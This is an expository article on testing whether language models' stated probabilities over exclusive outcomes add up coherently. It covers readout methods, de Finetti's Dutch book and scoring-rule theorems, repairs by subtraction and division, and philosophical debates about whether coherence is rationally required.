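# Testing language models' probability judgments for coherence across exclusive outcomes

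## What it means for a model's probabilities to add up

A coherence test checks whether the probabilities that a language model gives to related events fit together. Suppose a central bank will announce next month whether it will keep its interest rate the same, cut it or raise it. Someone asks a language model for the probability of each outcome in a separate session. The model gives 0.5 to no change, 0.4 to a cut and 0.3 to a rise. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but they add up to 1.2 rather than 1, so they cannot all belong to one consistent forecast.

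An event here is anything that either happens or does not. The word also covers statements that are already true or false, since a model can be as unsure about a historical fact as about next month's interest rate. A partition is a set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, so its outcomes are exclusive (no two can occur together) and exhaustive (they cover every possibility). Stated probabilities are coherent when they could all come from a single probability distribution.

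For a partition with outcomes E₁, …, Eₙ this comes down to simple arithmetic. Each stated probability p(Eᵢ) must lie between 0 and 1, and the partition sum

p(E₁) + p(E₂) + … + p(Eₙ)

must equal 1. The partition sum is the total a model reaches when it answers about each outcome separately; for the central bank it is 1.2. The smallest partition is a negation pair, a statement and its negation. Coherence also constrains events that combine several outcomes. If the same model gave 0.8 to "the bank will change its rate", that would clash with the 0.4 and 0.3 it gave to a cut and a rise, which come to 0.7.

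The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone who bets according to incoherent probabilities can be made to lose money whatever happens. He also showed that some other set of probabilities would score better than the incoherent ones whatever the outcome.

A tester has to make sure that the outcomes form a partition. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that gives the Democratic and Republican parties a probability of 0.6 each of winning the 2024 US presidential election. They cannot both win, so a total of 1.2 is incoherent. But a model that gave them 0.5 and 0.4 would be coherent, because the remaining 0.1 may be the probability that a third candidate wins. When outcomes are exclusive but not exhaustive, only a total above 1 is incoherent.

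When outcomes can occur together, their probabilities can add up to more than 1. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) uses questions for which two passages in a list both support the answer. A perfect model would give each of the two a probability near 1, for a total near 2.

One way to remove the doubt is to state the partition in the question, as Li, He and Li (2026) do for 160 items in *Beyond Calibration*. In 100 of them, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the first makes the second definitely true, definitely false, or neither. Each of these questions opens with a paragraph that defines the three labels and states that exactly one applies.

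### How a probability comes out of a language model

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), not for events in the world. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of the input "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

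A language model's next-token probabilities add up to 1 at each step, but this does not guarantee coherence across exclusive outcomes. A partition sum adds probabilities from separate prompts, one for each outcome, and each prompt has its own distribution over next tokens. For example, the model can give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 both when asked about a rate cut and when asked about a rate rise, even though each distribution adds up to 1.

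To test coherence, then, one first needs a readout, a method for taking the probability of an event from the model. Five are common.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for a number. A probability that the model writes out this way is called a verbalized probability. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) have models forecast stock returns and ask them to reply with a single number between 0 and 1, to four decimal places. Other prompts ask for a score from 0 to 100. The model generates this number token by token, like any other text.

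A tester with access to the model's output layer can read the next-token probabilities directly instead of relying on what the model writes. The first-token probability is the probability that the output layer gives to an answer word, such as "yes", as the next piece of text. Li and colleagues instruct the model to answer with one word, yes or no, and take the 100 most likely next tokens. They add up the probabilities of all the tokens that amount to "yes" ("Yes", "yes" with a leading space, and so on) and do the same for "no". They then divide each total by the sum of the two, because some probability always goes to tokens that are neither. The method works well when an answer is a single token but breaks down for longer answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives the example of three-letter airport codes, which a model may have to spell out over several tokens.

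Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a variant for open-ended questions. The model proposes an answer. The tester then shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of "True", written P(True). Implementations differ in whether they rescale this probability. *Inside-Out* (2025) computes it over only the two reply letters, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, so the two probabilities always total 1. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of the "True" letter without rescaling it.

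Another approach estimates a model's probabilities by counting its answers instead of using the confidence it reports. Because the system draws tokens at random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, draw 16 answers to each question, have a language model group those that mean the same thing, and use each group's share as its probability. If 8 of 16 answers name George Washington, Washington gets a probability of 0.5. Matta and colleagues openly state that this method assumes the spread of a model's answers reflects its uncertainty about the world. That assumption is far from obvious, because a model might judge an answer only slightly more likely than the alternatives and still give it nearly every time.

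The last readout comes from typed-decision models, a new kind of system that returns probabilities instead of text. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, define the interface. The user supplies a text and one or more yes/no or multiple-choice questions, each with a closed list of options, and the model returns a distribution over exactly those options. TypeSafe released Jev, the first model sold under this description, on 15 September 2026. By November, one public leaderboard listed about 150 open models of the same kind, according to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026). TypeSafe has not published how Jev computes its probabilities. Most of the open models whose workings Tang and Zheng could document use something close to the first-token method, restricted to the permitted answers.

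These readouts can give different results for the same model and the same question. It isn't even settled whether written or token-based confidence is more trustworthy, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the answer can depend on how one measures. A coherence result therefore always applies to a model and a readout together.

### Asking separately and asking together

Some readouts produce numbers that add up to 1 whatever the model does. The main case is a single multiple-choice question, where the tester might list the bank's three options as A, B and C and read the probability of each letter. The three raw numbers may total 0.95, with the rest on other tokens. The software then divides each by 0.95 so that they total 1. Typed-decision models return probabilities that already add up when the question is multiple-choice. If the tester instead samples repeated answers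 and counts them, the shares also total 1 because each sample belongs to exactly one group.

Rescaled numbers are coherent over the partition only because dividing by the sum would make any numbers coherent. In the opening example, dividing 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 by 1.2 gives about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. A model that had answered 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15, which sum to 0.6, would end up with the same three figures. Someone who sees only the rescaled figures cannot tell whether the model overstated or understated every outcome.

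When Munot gave Jev and a rival model, Liquid d1, lists in which no option was correct, both still returned probabilities that added up to 1, so the total did not indicate whether a list contained the correct answer. On average, their top choice got a probability between 0.49 and 0.87.

Rescaling within a yes/no question is less of a problem because a coherence test can still detect inconsistencies between questions. Rescaling makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to "Will the bank cut its rate?" add up to 1, but it doesn't make them consistent with the model's answers to a question about a rise or to "Is it true that the bank will *not* cut its rate?".

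The test needs separate questions, but how separate they are is a choice. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the model in its own session, without the other questions or answers, because real questions often come from different users. They also ran a version that lists all 14 events about a stock's next-day return in one prompt. This version is easier because the model sees all the events together and can choose its last few numbers to fit the earlier ones. A model could pass it and still contradict itself from one user to the next. Typed-decision models accept several questions in one request but, by design, evaluate each without seeing the answers to the others, so sharing a request should not let them fit later answers to earlier ones.

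Answers to separate questions do not always have to agree. If a user asks which of three departments should handle a complaint, perhaps none should, and three low yes/no answers would be correct. Li and colleagues report a similar warning in TypeSafe's documentation: a multiple-choice question is relative to its options, a yes/no question is absolute, and the company does not promise that the two will match. This warning is reasonable for ordinary questions, but it has much less force when each question states that exactly one of three labels applies, as in their study. The requirement that the answers agree then follows from the wording of the questions.

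The demand that probabilities add up to 1 seems to have a second limit, because coherence is a standard for a single set of opinions. If a model plays an optimist in one session and a pessimist in the next, its probabilities across the two sessions may not need to add up to 1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions.

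### Accuracy, calibration and repetition

A forecast's coherence is separate from its accuracy, which is how close its probabilities are to what happened. Suppose the central bank leaves its rate unchanged. A model that gave probability 1 to a rise and 0 to the other two outcomes was coherent but as wrong as it could be. A model that gave 0.9 to no change and 0.1 to each alternative was close to the truth but incoherent, because its partition sum is 1.1. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. No set of questions will reveal an inconsistency in that opinion.

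Calibration is agreement, averaged over many cases, between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the statements to which a calibrated model gives 0.6, about 60% turn out true. The averaging leaves room for contradictions in individual cases. Take ten days of weather forecasts in which the model answers separately about rain and about no rain:

| Days | Probability of rain | Probability of no rain | Total | What happened |
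|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Rain or no rain, in any mixture |
| Five days | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Rain on four days, none on one |

On each of the first five days, the model gave 0.6 to both rain and no rain. On each of the other five, it gave 0.6 to rain and 0.2 to no rain, and it rained on four of them. Of the fifteen statements given 0.6, nine were true (five from the first five days and four from the rest), or 60%. Of the five given 0.2, one was true, or 20%. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, although none of its ten pairs is coherent, since each adds up to 1.2 or 0.8 instead of 1. A model can also be coherent but badly calibrated, for example if it always gives 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to no rain in a place where it rains half the time.

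A model's probabilities can add up and match the observed frequencies, yet still be useless. Li and colleagues describe a model that always gives 1/3 to each of three labels. Its probabilities add up to 1, and they match the frequencies because one label in three is correct, but they give no information about the item in question.

A model can also give the same answers every time without being coherent. If the model in the opening example always returned 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, it would be completely stable, but its partition sum would still be 1.2. Andrews and Sarkar found something close to this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Across five repetitions, 95% of its answers were identical, but its forecasts were still incoherent.

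Instability can look like incoherence. A model might favor probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three outcomes on one run, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on the next. Both sets are coherent. But a tester who gets the first answer from the first run and the other two from the second will record 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and conclude that the partition sum is 1.2. Careful testers therefore repeat their questions and estimate a noise floor, which is the apparent incoherence that a coherent model would show just because its answers vary.

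### Testing without an answer key

Measuring accuracy or calibration requires knowing what happened. For forecasts this means waiting, and the wait is often longest for the questions that matter most for long-term decisions. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve by or in 2028, four years after they published it. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead. Both groups could look for contradictions the same day the model answered, because the partition sum depends only on the model's answers and the logical relations among the questions.

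Testing a model on past events does not fully solve the problem. The outcome may be in the model's training data, in which case a good score shows memory rather than foresight. For a new kind of event, there may also be no past questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of pandemics before 2020.

Sometimes it is hard to defend any single answer as the correct one. Li and colleagues took their sentence pairs from a collection in which 100 people had labelled each pair. For one pair, about screening patients for substance abuse, 60 people chose "contradiction", 37 chose "neutral" and 3 chose "entailment". People can reasonably disagree about which label the model should favour, but its three probabilities should still add up to 1.

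## Why incoherent probabilities lose: bets and scores

De Finetti's two results, the sure loss from bets and the worse score, have short proofs for a partition, which also show that coherent probabilities have neither defect. The central bank example illustrates both results, with probabilities of 0.5 for no change, 0.4 for a cut and 0.3 for a rise.

### A sure loss from bets

A unit bet on an event pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. From the end of 1929, de Finetti relied on a thought experiment in which a person's probability for an event is the price at which that person would buy or sell unit bets on it, in any amount (Regazzini, 2012, *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*). A forecaster who gives a rate cut a probability of 0.4 would therefore buy or sell a unit bet on it for 0.4. The other person, called the bettor, chooses the events, the amounts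 and who buys.

At prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the bettor sells the forecaster a unit bet on each outcome and collects 1.2. Exactly one outcome will occur, so the bettor pays out 1. The forecaster loses 0.2 whatever the bank does, which makes this set of bets a Dutch book. If the prices had added up to 0.8, the bettor would have made a Dutch book by buying all three bets for 0.8 and collecting 1.

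By de Finetti's betting theorem, prices p₁, …, pₙ between 0 and 1 on a partition allow a Dutch book if and only if they do not add up to 1. The example contains half of the proof, which is that such prices allow a Dutch book. If the partition sum T is above 1, the bettor sells one bet on every outcome and gains T − 1. If T is below 1, the bettor buys one bet on every outcome and gains 1 − T.

The other half is that coherent prices leave the bettor no sure profit, however clever the combination of bets. Let the bettor sell bᵢ unit bets on outcome i, where a negative number means buying. If outcome k occurs, the bettor's profit is

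(b₁p₁ + … + bₙpₙ) − bₖ.

The average of this profit over the n outcomes, weighted by the prices, is (b₁p₁ + … + bₙpₙ) − (b₁p₁ + … + bₙpₙ) = 0, because the prices add up to 1. If the bettor made money in every outcome, the average would be positive, so the bettor must fail to make money in at least one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this half of the theorem to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who independently proved general versions in 1955. Without it, the theorem would give no reason to be coherent, since coherent forecasters might be just as exposed to a sure loss.

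A bettor can also profit when the forecaster's price for an event differs from the total price of the exclusive outcomes that make it up. Suppose the forecaster prices "the bank will change its rate" at 0.8, a cut at 0.4 and a rise at 0.3. The bettor sells the forecaster the first bet for 0.8 and buys the other two for 0.7. If the rate changes, the bettor pays 1 on the first bet and collects 1 on one of the others. If the rate stays the same, none of the bets pays out. The bettor keeps 0.1 in both cases.

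### A worse score in every outcome

De Finetti had a misgiving about his betting test. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, explain, he worried that forecasters might set their prices with an eye to what the bettor believes. The prices would then no longer reveal the forecasters' own opinions. His second test has no bettor. After the event, the forecaster pays a penalty for each stated probability: the square of its distance from 1 if the outcome occurred, or from 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score, which takes its name from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for rating weather forecasts. If outcome k of a partition occurs, the total penalty for the numbers x₁, …, xₙ is

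Bₖ(x) = (1 − xₖ)² + the sum of xᵢ² over all the other outcomes.

For 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the penalty if the bank leaves its rate unchanged is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.5.

The reason for squaring is that it makes honesty the best policy. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, take a forecaster who believes that an event has a probability of 0.6. If the forecaster announces 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the same exaggeration would pay, because the expected penalty would fall from 0.48 to 0.47. In general, a forecaster who believes p and announces x expects a squared penalty of

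p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at x = p and nowhere else. A scoring rule is strictly proper when reporting one's belief is the only way to get the best expected score.

De Finetti's scoring theorem is that a forecast is dominated under the Brier score if and only if it is incoherent. To prove that every incoherent forecast over a partition is dominated, subtract the same amount, d = (T − 1)/n, from each of its numbers. The new numbers q₁, …, qₙ add up to 1, and whichever outcome k occurs,

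Bₖ(p) − Bₖ(q) = (T − 1)²/n.

Multiplying out the squares confirms this. The penalty Bₖ(x) equals the sum of the xᵢ², minus 2xₖ, plus 1. Going from q to p adds d to every number. This raises the sum of squares by 2d + nd², because the qᵢ add up to 1, and raises 2xₖ by 2d. The 2d terms cancel, so the penalty rises by nd², which is (T − 1)²/n.

In the central bank example, d is 0.2/3, or about 0.0667, and the repaired forecast is (0.433, 0.333, 0.233). The penalty falls by 0.04/3, or about 0.0133, whichever of the three outcomes occurs. When the total is below 1, d is negative, so the same formula raises each number.

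Subtracting the same amount from every number can push a small one below zero. The forecast (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) adds up to 1.5, and taking 0.167 from each number would leave the third at −0.067. De Finetti's geometric proof also covers this case. In this proof, a forecast over three outcomes is a point in space. The outcomes are the corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coherent forecasts fill the flat triangle between them, and the Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the outcome that occurs. The repair moves the incoherent forecast p to its projection π, the nearest point of the triangle.

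Now draw lines from π to p and from π to any corner. The angle between them cannot be less than a right angle. If it were, a small step from π toward that corner would stay inside the triangle and end up closer to p, so π would not be the nearest point. It follows, as in Pythagoras' theorem, that

|p − corner|² ≥ |π − corner|² + |p − π|².

Replacing p with its projection π therefore lowers the penalty by at least the squared distance between them, whichever outcome occurs. For example, the projection of (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) is (0.6, 0.4, 0), which lowers the penalty by 0.09 if either of the first two outcomes occurs and by 0.29 if the third does. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies the same inequality to language models' probabilities.

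It remains to show that no forecast dominates a coherent one. Take the penalties that a forecast x would receive in the n outcomes and average them, using a coherent forecast p as the weights. The result is

p₁B₁(x) + … + pₙBₙ(x) = |x − p|² + a constant that does not depend on x.

This average is lowest only when x = p. Any forecast that scored at least as well as p in every outcome would have an average at least as low, so it would have to equal p.

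The geometric proof also covers overlapping events. Each possible outcome can be written as a list with a one for every event that occurs and a zero for every event that doesn't, and de Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of those lists. Predd and colleagues give an example with two events, where the first cannot happen without the second. Forecasting 0.95 for the first and 0.55 for the second is incoherent. Forecasting 0.6 and 0.9 instead gives a lower penalty in all three possible cases: 0.17 against 0.205 if both events occur, 0.37 against 1.105 if only the second does, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does.

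The two theorems are closely connected because the correction that improves the score can also serve as a list of bets. In the central bank example, the correction subtracts 0.0667 from each number. A bettor who sells the forecaster 0.0667 of a unit bet on each outcome takes in 0.08 and pays out 0.0667, for a sure profit of 0.0133, which equals the improvement in the score. For any incoherent forecast, the same fact about angles guarantees that bets in proportion to p − π make a profit.

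### Subtracting and dividing

De Finetti's theorem does not support the usual repair, which is to divide the numbers by their total. For the central bank example, the Brier penalties are:

| Forecast | No change | Cut | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| Subtract 0.0667: (0.433, 0.333, 0.233) | 0.487 | 0.687 | 0.887 |
| Divide by 1.2: (0.417, 0.333, 0.250) | 0.514 | 0.681 | 0.847 |

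If the rate stays the same, dividing makes the penalty worse. It takes 0.083 from the largest number and only 0.05 from the smallest, so it hurts the score most when the favorite wins. The divided forecast is coherent, so no forecast dominates it. But it does not dominate the original either, so someone who switches to it may get a worse score.

Pettigrew (2017) compares the two repairs in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*. One of his imaginary flu experts gives 0.5 to a pandemic in 2019 and 0.1 to no pandemic. Adding the same amount to each number gives 0.7 and 0.3, while dividing each by 0.6 gives 0.83 and 0.17. Each result is the nearest coherent forecast under a different measure of distance. Adding minimizes the squared distance behind the Brier score, and dividing minimizes the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, an information-theory measure that also applies to numbers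 that do not add up to 1. Dividing gives the more extreme forecast when a negation pair totals less than 1, as here, but subtracting the same amount from each number does so when the total is above 1.

This second measure leads to a scoring rule under which dividing does dominate. Charge x − ln x for an event that occurs and x for one that does not. A forecaster who believes p and announces x then expects to pay x − p ln x, which is lowest at x = p, so the rule is strictly proper. Over a partition, the charges add up to

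T − ln pₖ.

This is the usual logarithmic penalty on the outcome that occurred, with the forecast's total added as a charge. Dividing by T changes the penalty to 1 + ln T − ln pₖ, an improvement of T − 1 − ln T. That quantity is positive for every total other than 1 and does not depend on which outcome occurs. (The exception is an outcome with probability 0, which costs an infinite penalty before and after.) For the central bank example it is about 0.0177:

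| Forecast | No change | Cut | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.893 | 2.116 | 2.404 |
| Subtract 0.0667 | 1.836 | 2.099 | 2.455 |
| Divide by 1.2 | 1.875 | 2.099 | 2.386 |

Under this rule it is subtraction that has no guarantee, since it does worse than the original if the bank raises its rate.

Without the added charge, the penalty is just −ln pₖ, which depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred and so does not discourage high probabilities for the wrong answers. The original forecast then beats its divided version by ln 1.2, or about 0.18, in every outcome, and a forecaster who gives 1 to all three outcomes gets a perfect penalty of 0 every time. The plain penalty does no harm if all the forecasts already add up to 1, because a higher probability for one answer then means lower probabilities for the others. When the probabilities come from separate questions,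 however, it favors whichever model has the more inflated totals. A tester can also avoid the problem by adding a penalty of −ln(1 − x) for each event that does not occur, which makes the log score strictly proper for separate questions.

### Other scoring rules

The scoring theorem also holds for penalties other than the squared one. The statistician Leonard Savage described a general class of strictly proper rules in 1971, but according to Schervish and colleagues, he went into little detail about whether the same forecasts count as incoherent under all those rules. Predd and colleagues gave a full proof for finitely many events. They require that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate events. The rule can differ between events, but each rule must be strictly proper and continuous, so that a tiny change in a probability never makes the penalty jump. Under these conditions,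 for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible case, and no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every case.

Their proof follows de Finetti's, with a different notion of distance. Every rule of this kind comes from a strictly convex function φ, meaning one whose graph curves upward everywhere. The penalty for announcing x, when the truth is i (1 or 0), is

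−φ(x) − φ′(x)(i − x).

Apart from a fixed amount, this is the gap at i between the curve and its tangent at x, known as a Bregman divergence. Setting φ(x) = x² − x gives the Brier score, and φ(x) = x ln x − x gives the log penalty with the total added. The inequality for projections also holds for these divergences, so moving to the nearest coherent forecast again improves the score in every case. Which coherent forecast is nearest depends on φ, so different scoring rules lead to different repairs.

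The result is weaker if a scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper, meaning that some other report may score as well as the honest one. Some coherent forecast will then score at least as well as an incoherent one whatever the outcome, but not necessarily better. An extreme example is a rule that gives every forecast a score of zero.

Schervish and colleagues examined rules that are strictly proper but not continuous. Under mild assumptions, a forecast is still dominated exactly when it is incoherent, provided that the rival forecast can be randomized. But they also construct a case in which no coherent forecast does at least as well as the incoherent one in every outcome. Additivity matters less, since *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) derives domination under much weaker conditions than the additivity that Predd and colleagues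 assumed.

### What the betting argument assumes

The theorems are mathematics and beyond dispute. Philosophers disagree about whether they show that a forecaster *ought* to be coherent. To reach that conclusion from bets takes four premises:

1. A forecaster who gives an event the probability p should be willing to buy or sell a unit bet on it for p.
2. A forecaster who should accept each of several bets should accept all of them together.
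3. If the probabilities are incoherent, some set of these bets loses money whatever happens.
4. It is irrational to have probabilities that commit one to a sure loss.

Only the third is a theorem. Many presentations combine the first two, but *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates them and calls the second the Package Principle.

An obvious objection to the first premise is that a forecaster can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bettor who finds the losing combination. The philosopher Alan Hájek added that incoherence can also produce sure gains. If a foolish bettor bought the three central bank bets from the forecaster for 1.2 instead of selling them, the forecaster would be certain to profit. By the logic of the original argument, this "Czech book" would be a reason to be incoherent. Hájek's solution is to assume that forecasters accept any bet that looks fair *or favorable*.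 A coherent forecaster would then also sell those overpriced bets, so everyone can make sure gains but only incoherent forecasters face sure losses.

The second premise can fail when the stakes are money. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books describes someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus home. This person might accept either of two bets that each risk two dollars, but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. One reply is to set the stakes in units of value to the person instead of dollars, so that the value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values. But this assumes that values add up, which is close to what the argument is meant to show about probabilities. The premise is reasonable for bets small enough that losing both wouldn't leave the person short of money they need.

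A more basic difficulty is that a language model has no money to lose and need not care about losing it. The best reply goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who raised the possibility of a Dutch book in 1926, and the American philosopher Brian Skyrms developed it. On this view, the bets only illustrate an inconsistency that is already in the probabilities, whether or not anyone bets. Betting on every central bank outcome guarantees a payment of 1, but prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 value that payment at 1.2. A bet on a rate change pays exactly what a bet on a cut and a bet on a rise pay together, yet the model's probabilities imply prices of both 0.8 and 0.7 for the same payment.

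Critics reply that an agent's probabilities alone do not determine how much a bet is worth to it. David Christensen tried to avoid this objection by imagining "simple agents" that care only about money. He argued that if such an agent's probabilities justify bets that are certain to lose, the probabilities are at fault, and would be in anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry objects that the agent's preferences also helped to produce the bad bets, so it is not clear that the fault lies entirely in the probabilities. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued that the usual test for a fair bet, which weights the gain by p and the loss by 1 − p, already assumes that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.

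These objections weaken the claim that incoherence is always irrational, but they matter less when somebody acts on a model's probabilities. A company that uses a model to price contracts has money to lose, even if the model does not, and ends up holding all the bets. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who found that Dutch books can directly exploit language models' incoherent probabilities.

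Another objection is that coherence is too strict a requirement. A person may reasonably be unsure of a mathematical theorem, although the probability axioms require certainty about every logical truth. Dragonevskiy notes that checking whether a large set of probabilities is coherent is, in general, as hard as problems believed to have no efficient solution. This excuses some incoherence across many complicated statements. It is a poor excuse when the outcomes form a partition and are listed in the question as exclusive, because the only requirement is then that a few numbers add up to 1.

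### What the scoring argument assumes

The scoring argument avoids money altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A continuous, strictly proper scoring rule measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth.
2. It is irrational to hold probabilities if some alternative is closer to the truth in every possible case, and nothing in turn dominates that alternative.
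3. For every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent alternative of this kind.

It follows that rational probabilities are coherent. The third premise is the theorem, and most of the dispute is about the first.

*Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* argues that requiring strict propriety already assumes that forecasts should be coherent. The chapter replaces the square in the Brier score with other powers and finds which forecasts dominate. With more than two outcomes, any power above 1 except 2 favors numbers that do not add up to 1. For example, with cubes and three outcomes, the coherent forecast of 1/3 for each has a penalty of 0.370 whichever outcome occurs, but 0.414 for each, a total of 1.24, has a penalty of only 0.343. In the chapter's own example, with 28 outcomes and fourth powers, the best equal numbers are 1/4 each, which add up to 7. All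 these rules reward high numbers for true outcomes and low numbers for false ones, so if accuracy means only that, it does not by itself require coherence.

The chapter also argues that the Brier score rewards incoherent forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the central bank forecaster calculates the expected total penalty by weighting the three outcomes by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The forecaster minimizes this expectation by announcing 0.417, 0.333 and 0.250, which are the original numbers divided by 1.2. If the forecaster instead considers each question separately, weighing each outcome against its negation, the best announcements are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. This conflict comes from the incoherent beliefs as much as from the rule, because those beliefs give one set of weights for the partition and another for each yes/no question.

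The philosopher James Joyce defended strict propriety with cases where the right probabilities are known. For a fair die, the correct probability of each face is 1/6. If an accuracy measure led someone with those probabilities to expect a better score from other numbers, it would rule out the correct answer in advance. Joyce argued that any coherent set of probabilities could be the right response to some evidence, so under a good measure, someone who holds a coherent set must expect it to score best. Critics object that this requirement covers only coherent probabilities, and Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew asked why it should not cover incoherent ones too.

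A more modest defense applies to testing forecasts and does not depend on a theory of rational belief. Brier wanted to stop weather forecasters from improving their ratings by announcing something other than their best forecasts. If a forecaster gives the same probabilities on many occasions, the Brier score is best when they match how often each outcome occurred. Those frequencies add up to 1 because each occasion has exactly one outcome. Under the cubed penalty, a forecaster facing three equally frequent outcomes would score best by announcing 0.414 for each, which would mislead anyone who read those numbers as frequencies. This is a good reason to score forecasts with a strictly proper rule, though it does not prove that every rational degree of belief must be a probability.

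The second premise, that one should avoid dominated forecasts, has an exception when the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a mind reader controls whether a statement is true, and will make it true if you give 0.8 to the statement and 0.1 to its negation, but will otherwise arrange for your forecast to be inaccurate. The incoherent pair then gets the best available score. Joyce and Pettigrew both accept this exception and restrict the argument to forecasts that do not affect the outcome. A model's private answer about next month's interest rate meets that condition, but a published forecast that the central bank reads might not.

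### A better forecast exists, but which one?

Both theorems show that an incoherent forecast is flawed, but neither identifies the correct probabilities. Some coherent forecasts dominate an incoherent one, but others can score worse. For example, a forecast that gives a rate rise probability 1 is coherent, and no rival dominates it. Yet if the bank leaves its rate unchanged, that forecast's Brier penalty is 2, four times that of the incoherent forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.3).

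The forecasts that beat an incoherent one also depend on the scoring rule. Aaron Bronfman objected that if several rules are legitimate and the replacements differ between them, a replacement that is safe under one rule may be risky under another, so the forecaster might reasonably keep the original forecast. The central bank example shows how this could happen, since the subtracted forecast is a safe improvement only under the Brier score and the divided one only under the log penalty with the total added. In this example, (0.425, 0.329, 0.246) beats the original under both rules, whatever the bank does. But the theorem guarantees only that each rule has a replacement, not that one replacement works for all legitimate rules.

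Evidence can also conflict with the guarantee. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine a trick coin with a known 0.7 chance of landing heads. Someone gives 0.7 to heads, as the evidence requires, but 0.6 to tails. Lowering tails to 0.3 would make the forecast coherent and keep heads at the known chance, but the new forecast would not dominate the original, because if the coin lands tails, the Brier penalty rises from 0.65 to 0.98. Every coherent forecast that does dominate the original puts heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, which contradicts the known chance. Easwaran and Fitelson conclude that the person may have good reason not to move to any of these forecasts.

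With a 0.7 chance of heads, the expected penalty is 0.51 for the original forecast (0.7, 0.6), 0.465 for the nearest coherent forecast (0.55, 0.45) and 0.42 for (0.7, 0.3). Projecting to the nearest coherent forecast is certain to improve the score, but the forecast that uses the evidence improves it more on average. A tester who sees only 0.7 and 0.6 can calculate the first repair but not the second, because they can't tell which number is wrong.

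## How incoherence is measured

The simplest measure of incoherence is how far a partition sum is from 1. But even for a question with only three possible answers, a model's probabilities can sum to 1 and still be incoherent.

### Ten questions about three labels

Li and colleagues ask ten questions about each item, which must have exactly one of three labels. Nine are yes/no questions, three for each label k. They ask whether the label is k, whether it is not k, and whether it is either of the other two. Call the probabilities of "yes" sₖ, nₖ and dₖ. The tenth is a multiple-choice question, which gives label k the probability cₖ. If all ten answers come from one distribution, they satisfy these requirements:

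| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation pair | sₖ + nₖ = 1 |
| Partition sum | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| A label and "either of the other two" | sₖ + dₖ = 1 |
| "Either of the other two" and its parts | dₖ = sᵢ + sⱼ |
| Two descriptions of the same event | dₖ = nₖ |
| A label and a wider event that contains it | sₘ ≤ nₖ and sₘ ≤ dₖ, for m other than k |
| Yes/no and multiple-choice answers | sₖ = cₖ |

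A model can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, if it gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the three labels and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to their negations, every negation pair adds up to 1, but the partition sum is 1.2 instead of 1.

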